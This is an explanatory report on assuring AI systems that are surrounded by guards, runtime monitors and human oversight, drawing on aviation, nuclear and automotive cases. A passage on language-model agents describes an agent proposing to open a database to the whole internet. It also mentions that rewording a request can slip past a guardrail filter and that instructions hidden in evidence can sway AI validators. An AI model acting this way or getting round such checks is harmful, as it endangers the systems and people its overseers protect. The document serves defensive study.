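# Assurance of Guardrail and Runtime-Monitor Architectures for AI-Enabled Safety Systems

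## What a guarded AI system is and what it means to assure one

A guarded AI system is a machine or program in which a learned component does the work and a separate mechanism can stop it. The learned component, the *AI component*, might steer a car, fly a drone, run a process in a chemical plant or answer questions in writing. Its behaviour comes from data rather than a complete specification. The separate mechanism, the *guard*, detects danger and acts on it. Engineers fitted guards to railways and reactors long before they had AI components to guard, and much of what they learned still applies.

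They add a guard because they cannot show that the AI component is safe by itself. They then need *assurance* that the two are safe together. Assurance means grounds for justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says there must be good reasons to believe that the system will not do certain harmful things, or will do them no more than, say, once in a million occasions. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that the confidence covers only operation within a defined scope, and that the system must also achieve its intended outcomes. A guard that keeps a plant safe by shutting it down every hour would fail this last requirement.

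### A coolant valve and its guard

In an imaginary plant, an AI component uses readings of flow, pressure and temperature to open or close a coolant valve and keep the process efficient. The vessel may fail above 350 °C. A conventional guard, with its own thermometer and a few lines of fixed logic, shuts the plant down before the temperature reaches that point.

The guard must trip (trigger the shutdown) early enough to allow for the temperature rise that follows. Suppose that with the valve fully closed the temperature climbs 2 °C a second, and that a shutdown takes eight seconds to stop the climb. The temperature then rises another 16 °C after the guard trips, so a trip at 345 °C is too late. With a trip at 330 °C the temperature peaks at 346 °C, which is 4 °C below the 350 °C limit and leaves that much room for thermometer error.

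Every guard has the same three parts. The *monitor* detects the condition, here using the thermometer and its electronics. The *decision rule*, here "shut down at 330 °C", determines from the reading whether to act. The *recovery action* is the response, which is a shutdown in this plant but elsewhere may be a blocked output, a limit, a switch to another controller or a handover to a person. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for Britain's nuclear regulator, predicts that handovers will usually go to a person, because a conventional backup can rarely do the AI component's job.

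The recovery action should bring the system to a *safe state*, a condition in which it can stay without causing harm. Shutting the system down is not always enough. If the plant is a reactor, the fuel keeps giving off heat after the shutdown, so the shutdown must also take the valve out of the AI component's control and leave it open. An aircraft in flight cannot reach a safe state by shutting down.

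A *demand* is an occasion on which the guard must act to prevent harm. An *intervention* is an occasion on which it does act, rightly or not. Suppose the AI component closes the valve at full load and the temperature heads for 350 °C. This is a demand, and a shutdown at 330 °C is the right intervention. If the thermometer sticks at 310 °C and the guard does not act, that is a *missed demand*. A shutdown that starts at 345 °C is also a missed demand because it comes too late. If a wiring fault shuts down a cool plant, that is a *spurious intervention*. A log of interventions therefore includes false alarms but omits the occasions when the guard should have acted but did nothing.

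The usual measure of a guard is its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails on a demand chosen at random from a stated distribution. People tend to leave out the distribution. But if a guard catches every slow rise in temperature and misses the fast ones, its probability of failure depends on how often each kind occurs. That depends in turn on the *operating domain*, the conditions in which the system is meant to work.

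In this plant the AI component can create a hazard, while conventional equipment performs the safety function. If a neural network instead forecast the temperature and triggered the shutdown, the AI would perform the safety function itself. An error in the valve controller at worst creates a demand on the safety function, whereas an error in the shutdown network can cause a demand to be missed, with no other equipment to respond. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) lists the two arrangements separately. According to BSI, the British standards body, the planned successor keeps the same scope; one part of it was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments in April 2026.

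### Claims, evidence and argument

Engineers in critical industries justify their confidence in a system with an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it. For the plant, the top claim might be that within its operating domain the temperature exceeds 350 °C less than once in ten thousand years. One supporting claim is that the thermometer reads correctly to within 4 °C, which calibration records can support. Another is that the logic trips at 330 °C, which somebody can check by inspection or proof. Two more are that the shutdown stops the rise within eight seconds and that no valve setting makes the temperature climb faster than 2 °C a second. These supporting claims hold however good or bad the AI component is, but because the top claim includes a frequency, supporting it also requires a figure for how often demands arise, which depends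 on the AI component.

A *defeater* is a specific reason why a step in the case might be wrong. For example, a failed pump would cut the flow even with the valve open, so 2 °C a second may not be the worst case. Another defeater is that a steam leak could make both the AI component's thermometer and the guard's read low, so that the valve closes and the guard does not act. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which the AI component and the guard fail on the same occasion for the same reason.

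An assurance case can rest on something other than a guard. Adelard describes three arguments that an operator might make: the plant tolerates whatever the AI component does, other components or people prevent the hazards, or the AI removes larger risks than it introduces. A mechanical stop that keeps the valve from ever closing below a safe flow would support the first argument. The stop is not a guard, because it detects nothing, but it may well be the better solution. Adelard cautions that if every possible output is safe, a random number generator would be safe too, so the operator still has to explain why the plant needs AI.

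### Why an AI component resists ordinary assurance

Conventional assurance starts from a specification that covers every input, but nobody can write one for the tasks people give to AI. A designer can ask for software that identifies humans in an image, but cannot define the right answer for every arrangement of pixels. Adelard observes that if engineers had a rule that gave the expected output every time, they could probably build the function without AI. Instead, the training data serve as the specification, and they have gaps. Because a failure is a departure from the specification, and the specification is incomplete, nobody can list all the ways in which the component may fail.

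Neural networks are also opaque. In conventional software, a reviewer can trace a requirement through the design to the code that meets it. A neural network has millions or billions of numerical weights set by training, and a reviewer cannot trace a requirement to them in the same way. Errors are also harder to repair, because retraining to remove one can change the behaviour on unrelated inputs. Even the order of the training data can significantly affect the resulting model.

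Researchers disagree about how well they can explain the inner workings of neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, away from a long-term programme to understand the mechanisms fully. Cammarata, who works at the company Goodfire, is far more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. In one older image model, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret; with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of them were. Even if the hypothesis is right, an assurance case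 needs more, because knowing what each neuron responds to does not show that the whole network behaves correctly throughout its operating domain.

That leaves testing. If a simple formula gives correct results at 200 °C and at 210 °C, a tester has some reason to trust it at 205 °C. An AI component's output often varies much less regularly with its input, so the component can pass two tests and still fail on a case between them. In an extreme example, researchers can make an image classifier give a completely different label by altering a picture in ways no human would notice. ISO/IEC lists both the missing specification and the limits of test coverage among the problems of verifying AI.

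Testing alone is not a practical way to establish very high reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb that after *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without one is about even. Commercial aircraft need a rate of catastrophic failure no worse than about one in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once. Regulators certify aircraft anyway, because engineers understand the design. If engineers are 95% confident beforehand that a system contains no faults, *n* hours of failure-free testing support a prediction of roughly 10*n* more. That prior confidence comes from examining the design, so an AI component loses most of this benefit. Adelard concludes that no one can currently demonstrate that an AI component is as reliable as conventional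 software.

### Trusting the AI component, or needing to trust it less

One response is to make the AI component itself trustworthy through careful training, fine-tuning, automated examination and protections inside the model. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the *trustworthiness perspective*. They prefer the *dependability perspective*, in which engineers trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that they understand well enough to assure.

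This approach is attractive because most of the argument then rests on the simple parts. If the operator of the coolant plant installs a new controller, the evidence about the thermometer, the logic and the shutdown remains valid, although the guard may have to intervene more or less often. The approach is older than machine learning. Engineers have long used it to fit off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin into critical systems.

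The argument for improving the AI component itself is that some guards need the same abilities as the component they guard. A conventional navigation system can detect when a drone has left its permitted airspace, but a guard on a self-driving car has to detect pedestrians, which usually requires machine learning. A simple emergency brake may not need machine learning, but it brakes abruptly and doesn't address many other hazards. Guards also add complexity and can introduce new hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such systems need both guards and a better AI component, and they describe a spectrum of approaches based on how much the assurance case relies on the AI component's quality.

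Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) are more combative in a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, where they call "aligning" opaque AI an intractable problem and want engineers to concentrate on using AI safely. This goes further than their own argument supports. They concede that where a language model provides most of a system's function, the checks will probably involve more AI. Somebody then still has to trust a learned component.

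For nuclear plants, at least, the people who would have to approve such systems lean towards dependability. Regulators, operators and developers worked together through a hypothetical case for an AI that spots anomalies in live plant data. The NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* gives their conclusion that explainable AI is essential but not sufficient where the safety implications are high, and that the foundation remains defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection so that one failure does not cause an accident.

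### What the word "guardrail" hides

A guard for a language model is usually called a *guardrail*. It is often a filter that checks the user's request before the model receives it, or the model's answer before the user sees it. The University of York's white paper *AI Guardrails* (2024) objects to the metaphor because people can see a barrier on a mountain road and engineers can crash-test it to find out what it will hold, but nobody can see where a model's guardrails are or how strong they are.

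The coolant guard is much closer to the road barrier, because its limit is a number on a drawing. A filter that should block instructions for making a poison has to divide all possible texts into allowed and blocked, and a reworded request may fall on the other side of that boundary. The word "guardrail" is also ambiguous. Bloomfield and Rushby use it for protections inside a model, which are part of making the AI component trustworthy, whereas a separate filter is properly a guard. A supplier who promises "guardrails" could mean either. York proposes to fix this by borrowing more specific kinds of risk control from safety engineering.

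### Three questions for anyone who must approve one

An architecture's *assurability* is whether it can be assured with existing methods and evidence that is practical to gather. The design largely determines this before any testing. Assurability is good for the coolant plant but poor for a car whose guard relies on learned vision.

An experiment meant to support a safety claim can test the guard alone or the whole system. In a *guard-level test*, engineers give the guard chosen inputs without the AI component it will protect against, for instance by heating the thermometer to 330 °C and timing the shutdown. A *whole-system test* runs the AI component, the guard, the recovery action and the environment together, so the guard is tested on the demands the AI component actually produces. Whole-system tests cost more, and dangerous situations may be so rare that a long run contains hardly any.

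Tests of the guard's interventions cannot establish on their own that the system is safe, because safety also depends on how often the AI component makes the guard intervene. Suppose tests show that the coolant guard fails on one demand in a thousand. The plant will overheat about once in a thousand years if the AI component causes one demand a year, but about once in three years if it causes one a day.

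## The main guard architectures and how each one works

The coolant guard can respond only by shutting the plant down. Other guards cap the AI component's output, hand control to a simpler controller, hold back a proposal until it has been checked, or alert a person. Each design depends on different parts working correctly, and a guard is of little use if those parts are as hard to trust as the AI component.

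### Fixed bounds

The simplest arrangement confines the AI component's output to a range in which every value is safe. The mechanical stop on the coolant valve is one way to do this. Adelard describes two others: the component may be unable to produce a value outside that range, or conventional software may cap its output. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for a cap. To keep a command *u* between −1 and 1, the cap outputs max(−1, min(1, *u*)), so a command of 0.4 passes unchanged and a command of 7 becomes 1.

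The cap does not test whether a command is right. It also does not have to bring the system to a safe state, because the system should never leave one. Engineers must trust the cap and the analysis behind it. The analysis has to cover combinations of outputs as well as single values, and it should also cover sequences of outputs. Adelard notes that an AI component's output can oscillate while its input is almost constant, and a valve that swings rapidly between two safe positions may cause damage that staying in either position would not.

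Few systems are simple enough for a guard to judge an action without considering the system's state. Gentle acceleration is harmless on an empty road but dangerous just in front of a wall, so a car's guard has to account for the car's speed and its distance from the wall.

### Runtime assurance, or Simplex

In *runtime assurance*, a monitor watches the system while the AI component controls it, and a switch transfers control to a simpler, verified backup controller when the system nears an unsafe state. The classic version is the *Simplex architecture*. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper on control systems by Seto and others, and its use in aerospace to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more broadly, as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

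*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex and highly optimised. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which engineers had understood well for decades. The normal controller should fly the aircraft only within the conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable.

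*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) sets out the switching rule as a formula. The monitor predicts the state that the AI component's command would produce one time step later. If that state is safe, the command goes through unchanged; otherwise, the backup's command replaces it.

A state is safe here only if the backup can keep the system from breaking a rule from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but is unsafe because no brakes could stop it in time. A car at speed *v* and distance *d* from the wall, with maximum braking deceleration *a*, is safe only if *v*² does not exceed 2*ad*.

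Suppose the car travels at 20 metres a second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, which gives a stopping distance of 25 metres. The monitor checks ten times a second. When the wall is 28 metres away, holding the speed would leave 26 metres at the next check, which is enough to stop, so the switch allows the command. When the wall is 26 metres away, the same command would leave only 24 metres, so the switch applies the brakes at once and the car stops a metre short of the wall. With weaker brakes the switch would have to act earlier, so the safe set depends on the backup.

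Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance, but this becomes intractable for complex systems, and the result is often much smaller than the true safe set. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup's manoeuvre at each step and check that it ends in a state the system can maintain, such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aeroplane. This is easier to compute, but the forecast is less accurate for longer manoeuvres.

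After a switch, a *latched* guard leaves the backup in control until the system meets a release condition. An *unlatched* guard returns control as soon as the state is safe again, which can cause rapid switching between controllers, known as chattering. Other guards alter the AI component's command only as far as safety requires, instead of switching to a backup. Hobbs and colleagues say these filters make smooth corrections, but Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) say in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that they introduce chattering. Jäger and colleagues prefer Simplex. Its main restriction is that a backup can recover only from a limited region, so they give the guard several backups to choose from.

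Engineers do not have to trust the AI component in this scheme, but they must trust the sensors, monitor, switch, backup and model of the system's motion. Sha asks them to verify that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the trusted software, that the backup runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they have assumed.

### The aviation standard, ASTM F3269

The standards body ASTM has turned this architecture into a practice for aircraft, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. The practice originated in work on unmanned aircraft, but its scope also allows use on manned aircraft and ground systems. ASTM still listed the 2021 edition in its 2026 volume of aircraft standards.

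F3269 uses the term *complex function* for any function that has not been assured by the usual methods, which may be an AI component. Four assured parts surround it. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a switch selects which output to use, and a recovery function keeps the aircraft in a safe state. ASTM distinguishes the predefined bounds, which the system must never cross, from the trigger threshold, at which the monitor acts. In the coolant plant these would be 350 °C and 330 °C. The first edition, from 2017, based the threshold on the total of the delays in sensing, deciding and starting the recovery, plus the time the recovery takes.

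The central idea is *coverage*. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the 2021 revision, explain that every condition in which the AI component operates needs both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe in that condition. If either is missing, the designer must build it or forbid operation in that condition. For example, a drone whose backup cannot land in strong wind has no coverage in strong wind, however good its monitor is. The guard's parts must also meet the level of assurance that the AI component's job would otherwise require.

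In one of the standard's examples, a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center has a *geofence*, a boundary it must not cross. If the drone crosses the boundary, the guard ends the flight so that the drone cannot reach a populated area. This guard monitors only the drone's position, so it does not need to examine the AI component.

### What a monitor can read

Adelard sorts monitors into three types. An *environment monitor* checks the AI component's inputs and operating conditions, a *health monitor* checks its internal state, and a *behaviour monitor* checks its outputs. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) adds monitors that check the state of the whole system, as the geofence does.

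*Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes an environment monitor for a Renault factory, where an AI component judges welds from photographs. In tests with altered images, the component's performance fell sharply outside certain ranges of brightness and blur. The monitor measures both and raises an alarm when an image falls outside either range. It caught at least 90% of the poor images but also raised many false alarms. A well-lit, sharp picture of an unfamiliar kind of weld could still pass.

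Engineers often cannot reduce an operating domain to a few measurable limits. They can instead train a detector to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but it depends on the training data and has many of the same problems as the AI component. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such detectors. Sometimes it is easier to control the environment, for example by installing lamps so that there is always enough light.

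Health monitors often use a confidence score. Developers may train the component to output one, derive it from the strength of the output signal, or test whether the answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. None of these methods guarantees that answers scored 0.99 will be right 99% of the time in operation. An unfamiliar input can produce a wrong answer with a high score, and the score usually comes from the component whose reliability is in doubt. Adelard therefore warns against treating any such score as a probability or basing reliability calculations on it.

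A behaviour monitor compares outputs with limits. Kaakai and Raffi propose doing this on three timescales. A check on the present detects a value that is out of bounds, a check on the recent past detects an oscillation, and a forecast detects a trend that will soon cross a limit. In 2023 they had results only for the first. Behaviour monitors miss outputs that are wrong but plausible, because these stay within the limits. The designer can tighten the limits, but then loses some of the benefit of using AI.

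### The safe region, the effective region and the operational envelope

Adelard uses three overlapping areas to determine where the limits should lie. The *safe region* contains the conditions in which the system remains safe, and engineers derive it from the hazard analysis. The *effective region* contains the conditions in which the supplier has found, from specifications and tests, that the AI component works well. The *operational envelope* is the range of normal operation, and it should lie inside both regions.

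A system can leave one of the two outer regions without leaving the other. Suppose the supplier tested the coolant controller only at full load, and the operator begins to run the plant at half load. The plant is still in the safe region but has left the effective one. A guard that reads only the temperature would not detect the problem, although there is no longer good reason to expect the controller to work. A failed pump could also push the plant out of the safe region while the controller performs exactly as designed. Adelard wants monitors to intervene in both cases.

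The effective region is harder to define because its boundary may involve many variables at once, and the AI component can still fail between tested points inside it.

### Correcting the output

In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) examine runtime assurance and three patterns that keep the AI component in use but correct it or share out its work. They think runtime assurance works well in aviation but doubt that it carries over easily to AI. Aviation rules grade the rigour of development from A, the strictest, to E. If the guard must meet level A, the AI component must still meet level C, and the monitor must detect all of the AI component's failure conditions in all operating conditions. Fenn and colleagues find it unclear whether anyone can meet either requirement. Cofer also questions whether engineers can build monitors and backups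 that are easier to verify than the AI component.

In *value overriding*, the guard replaces an uncertain estimate with a cautious one. For example, an AI component might estimate the friction between a car's tyres and the road. When its stated uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the guard substitutes a worst-case figure and the car drives as though the road were slippery. Engineers must be able to establish the worst case independently and trust the uncertainty estimate, which can be low even when the answer is wrong. Some versions accept more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky. Fenn and colleagues object that this reduces the margins that aircraft rules require for unforeseen conditions, and that recognising a low-risk situation may itself require the kind of perception that needs assuring.

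In *function modification*, the guard alters the AI component's outputs by a calculated amount. For example, when an object detector draws a box around an obstacle in an image, the box may cut off part of the obstacle. The guard enlarges the box by a factor based on how well boxes fitted real objects during training. The larger box provably contains the whole object if the original box fits as well as those in training. This method doesn't protect against obstacles the detector misses, because there is no box to enlarge.

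*Input partitioning* divides the inputs between two or more channels that perform the same function, at least one of which doesn't use AI. In one collision-avoidance system for drones, neural networks handle most inputs, and a lookup table handles those on which the networks are known to do badly. A selector must send each input to the right channel, and each channel must handle its share correctly. The conventional channel could in principle handle every input, so the main advantage of the networks is saving memory and power. Fenn and colleagues point out that this pattern doesn't reduce the assurance the networks need, because no backup covers them on the inputs they handle.

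### Checking a proposal before use

Some tasks leave time to check an output before it is used. Sha's example is a fast sorting program that nobody can verify. A small trusted wrapper lets the program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. When the program finishes, the wrapper goes through the list once to confirm it is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, a slower, verified program sorts the list instead. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, because checking a list's order is much easier than sorting it.

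Adelard sees a similar use for a *digital twin*, a simulation of a particular plant on which an operator can try out an AI component's plan. The AI component can fail most of the time, provided that conventional software can reliably pick out its good proposals, even if only one design in a hundred is good. But the system must be able to stay safely in its current state while the check runs and after a rejection. This is possible for a plant awaiting a new maintenance schedule, but not for a car about to hit something.

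The check covers only what the simulation represents. If it omits a worn valve, a plan that depends on the valve will pass. The criteria may also be too narrow. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that checks on self-driving vehicles focus on collisions and the drivable area. Its own check also tests whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. For an AI component that plans long sequences of actions across several systems, Adelard doubts that anyone could identify all the safe sequences. The monitor could then react only after the system had entered an unsafe state.

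### A guard that is itself an AI

When no conventional program can do the checking, the guard may need a learned monitor. Guardrails around language models often use a classifier, usually a smaller model, to score the request or the answer for forbidden content. The system refuses if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text. Some classifiers score the answer while the model is still generating it.

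A chatbot can easily reach a safe state by refusing. This is harder for an *agent*, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, because stopping halfway may leave a system broken. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a cloud-management agent that tries to fix a database connection by proposing to open the database to the whole internet. Fixed rules let the change through because it is well formed and the agent has permission to make it.

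He and Yu's guard makes the agent submit each change with the evidence behind it. A panel of AI validators, built on different models and assigned roles such as security auditor, then votes on the change. The validators have read-only access. Riskier changes need stronger agreement, and some roles have a veto. A conventional program makes the change only after verifying the signed votes. In the trials, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single validator, and typically added 1.5 to 4 seconds of delay.

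The final program is simple enough to trust in the ordinary way, but it enforces a judgement that still comes from learned models. Models with similar training can make the same mistake, so He and Yu assume, unless shown otherwise, that validators from one model family may always fail together. An attacker can also hide instructions in the evidence, and these may influence the validators as well as the agent.

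### A human supervisor

Adelard distinguishes three levels of human oversight. A person *in command* decides when the AI component acts and on which tasks. A person *in the loop* approves all of its decisions or only the important ones. A person *on the loop* supervises and can intervene. Adelard considers having a person in the loop the most realistic level for nuclear uses, with a person in command as an option for more critical ones. At every level, the person has to notice that something may be wrong, confirm that there is an error and stop it from doing more harm, often before anyone knows the cause.

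In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16, which dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount how the instructor saw the danger from another aircraft but could act only by radio, calling three times for the student to recover. A runtime assurance system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up.

Human supervisors may also stop paying close attention. Kaakai and Raffi expect inspectors at the Renault factory to become less attentive because almost all the welds are good. People who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve them carelessly, according to He and Yu. Even an alert supervisor may have no reason to suspect a plausible wrong answer. Correct, understandable explanations from the AI component would help, but Adelard finds that current methods do not produce them.

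### Several layers

Designers can combine these guards. In one example from F3269, a conventional recovery function backs up a learning autopilot, and a human pilot provides a further backup and can disengage the autopilot or take the controls.

Cofer describes a more elaborate arrangement for an aircraft taxiing on a runway. An AI component uses a camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line. Three monitors make their own estimates from satellite positioning, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and a selector chooses the one with the highest confidence. The guard can let the aircraft continue, slow it down or halt it. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, which avoids some unnecessary stops.

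Layers can conflict, so F3269 requires the monitor to make one unambiguous selection by a clear order of priority, but it leaves the logic to the designer. Fenn and colleagues warn that this logic may become so complex that it needs AI itself. Layers can also share errors. In Cofer's design, the image-processing estimate can reset the satellite-based position, so an error in one may pass to the other. In *TIGARS*, a project on self-driving vehicles, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommend diverse layers but tell engineers not to assume that the layers fail independently.

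The table lists what each architecture needs and how it typically fails.

| Architecture | Parts that must be trusted | Required safe state | Typical way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bounds | The cap or stop, and the analysis of all permitted outputs | None to switch to, since every permitted output is safe | A combination or sequence of permitted outputs does harm |
| Runtime assurance (Simplex) | Sensors, monitor, switch, backup and model of the system's motion | One that the backup can reach from the point of switching and then hold | The switch comes too late for the backup to recover |
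| Value overriding | The worst-case value and the uncertainty estimate | Continued operation on the worst-case value | The AI component is wrong but reports low uncertainty |
| Function modification | The correction and the data behind it | Continued operation on corrected outputs | The AI component misses an object, so there is nothing to correct |
| Input partitioning | The selector and every channel | Continued operation on the selected channel | An input goes to a channel that handles it badly |
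| Check before use | The checking program or simulation | The present state, for as long as the check takes | The simulation omits something important |
| AI as guard | The learned monitor and the program that enforces its verdict | Refusal or inaction that does no harm | An unfamiliar or manipulated input gets past both models |
| Human supervisor | The person, the displays and the means of intervening | One that the person has time to reach | The person notices too late or approves carelessly |
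| Several layers | The priority logic and the separation between layers | One for each layer's recovery action | One cause defeats several layers, or their actions conflict |

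## Design analysis: judging whether an architecture can be assured

A reviewer can sometimes reject a guarded system from its design alone. For example, if the guard and the AI component read the same thermometer, a faulty reading can affect both, and the reviewer can see this without running a test. Design analysis costs less than building and testing a system, and it shows which parts of the safety argument will need evidence later.

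In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) start by asking whether a monitor is feasible at all. Designers must be able to identify a region of operation that is both safe and effective, and to describe it in terms that are easier to assure than the AI component. They must also be able to detect when the system leaves that region, and to do something about it. In practice this comes down to five questions:

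1. Can engineers state the unsafe condition and measure it without AI?
2. Does the guard have trustworthy inputs of its own?
3. Is there a safe state, and enough time to reach it?
4. What could defeat the AI component and the guard together?
5. Is the system still useful once the guard has bounded it?

### How to answer them

Some unsafe conditions, such as a temperature above 350 °C, are easy to define and measure. Others, such as a pedestrian being about to step into the road, are much harder, and some depend on facts that are not in the data. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a language model that rewrites text. Its guard may be unable to distinguish a non-native speaker improving an essay from a plagiarist disguising one, because the words could be identical. Designers can sometimes avoid the difficulty by changing the system's task. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its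 own track does not need the sophisticated perception required on a shared road.

The guard's inputs matter as much as its logic. Several proposed guards for self-driving cars check each planned manoeuvre against rules about safe distances or traffic law. Bloomfield and Rushby object that some of them use the same picture of the road as the AI component. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the guard can apply its rules correctly and still approve a manoeuvre that endangers that pedestrian.

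A safe state has to be safe for everyone, not only for the machine. A car that stops abruptly protects its passengers from a collision ahead, but it may block an ambulance. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. The reviewer also needs to know what happens when the guard cannot sense its surroundings. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest an "eyes closed" strategy for a vehicle whose sensors have all failed, which in the simplest case means slowing down and stopping.

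A reviewer looks for anything shared that could defeat both parts at once, such as a power supply, a satellite signal, a software library or training data. Even separate equipment can fail together if the same situation is difficult for both parts. Bloomfield and colleagues compare two cases. Rain makes several learned sensors less accurate, but their errors will probably differ, so comparing them may reveal the problem. If a kind of object is missing from all the sensors' training data, they may all fail to identify it and agree with one another. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to validate that two such systems fail independently, although engineers can gain modest confidence that they do and can detect signs that they do not.

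Usefulness affects safety as well as commercial value. A guard that intervenes too readily can create hazards elsewhere, and an attacker may be able to trigger it to put the system out of service. The AI component may also have to avoid safe actions that would trigger the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car whose planner finds a safe and efficient manoeuvre but has to choose a worse one because the first would set off the emergency brake.

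### The perception problem

A self-driving car's perception software turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a *local model* of the road layout and nearby objects. Its planning software uses this model to choose a manoeuvre. Planning is fairly easy to guard, because conventional software can calculate from speeds, distances and braking ability whether a manoeuvre is safe. But the calculation is only as good as the local model, and engineers can build only a crude model without machine learning. This is the perception problem. The guard must detect other road users, so it may need machine learning itself, even though it was added to guard against machine learning.

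Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car's radar detected the woman, who was walking with a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then kept changing her label between vehicle, "other", bicycle and unknown, so it never established where she was heading. A guard that relied on the same tracking would have been unlikely to brake. Carmakers now combine their sensors in better ways, but nobody knows how to assure the result.

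One option is to use a guard that needs less information about its surroundings. For example, an automatic emergency brake can use radar and conventional software to detect an object ahead without identifying it. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider strong assurance feasible for such a brake in narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 miles an hour. They call such a set of conditions a *micro-ODD*, after "operational design domain", the car industry's term for the conditions in which a system is designed to operate.

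Outside those conditions, the emergency brake may do nothing, or it may cause harm by stopping the car for a false alarm or braking so hard that the car behind runs into it. Forward collisions are also only part of the danger. One US study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. The American Automobile Association found existing emergency brakes somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at junctions.

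A reasonable counterargument is that a guard may not need to understand how a danger arose, provided that it always picks a suitable response. Accidents arise in many ways, but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve. Engineers would still have to show that the guard always responds suitably, and a guard with better perception could have acted earlier and more gently. Designers must therefore choose between a guard that can be assured, which drivers may not accept, and one that behaves acceptably but that nobody can assure.

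### Bloomfield and Rushby's layered answer

They propose using both. Nuclear plants already have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and a shutdown system in case the limitation system fails. Only the shutdown system has to guarantee safety, but the limitation system makes expensive emergency shutdowns rarer.

In the car, an AI component does the driving and a conventional emergency brake provides the safety guarantee. A second AI-based system, with its own simpler local model, sits between them. Suppose the driving system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect an unidentified obstruction at close range and stop the car violently. The middle system would detect it earlier and change lanes as a precaution.

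Because the middle system carries no safety guarantee, it only has to make emergency braking rare enough to be tolerable, and fairly weak evidence may be enough to show that. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same reasoning to eight possible designs. A guard that shares the AI component's local model cannot be assured, even if its logic is verified. Giving the guard a separate learned model probably helps, but they still do not count it as assured. Combining two different perception systems into one model earns weak assurance. Every design they consider properly assured has a conventional emergency guard underneath. Very roughly, they take weak assurance to mean one failure in a thousand and strong assurance to mean one in a billion, though they call these figures speculative.

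The weak point is the emergency guard's coverage. If it handles only forward collisions, the guarantee covers only those, and protection against other hazards still depends on AI. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that coverage needs careful justification in a self-driving car. Their most elaborate design uses several emergency guards, each suited to its own micro-ODD, and a selector that activates the right one. This improves coverage but makes the selector critical, since choosing the city guard on a motorway could disable the protection the car needs. They think telling a motorway from a city street is simple enough to assure, perhaps even with machine learning. That seems plausible on a familiar road in clear weather, but less plausible at roadworks in snow.

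The longer-term hope is to assure the local model itself through *predictive processing*, in which the system uses the model to predict what the sensors should show next and corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. Most perception software instead works from the image to the objects. Suppose a vehicle that the car has been following vanishes from view. A conventional system might just delete it, but a predictive system would treat the disappearance as a prediction error and look for an explanation, such as a white lorry that has moved in between and is hard to see against the clouds.

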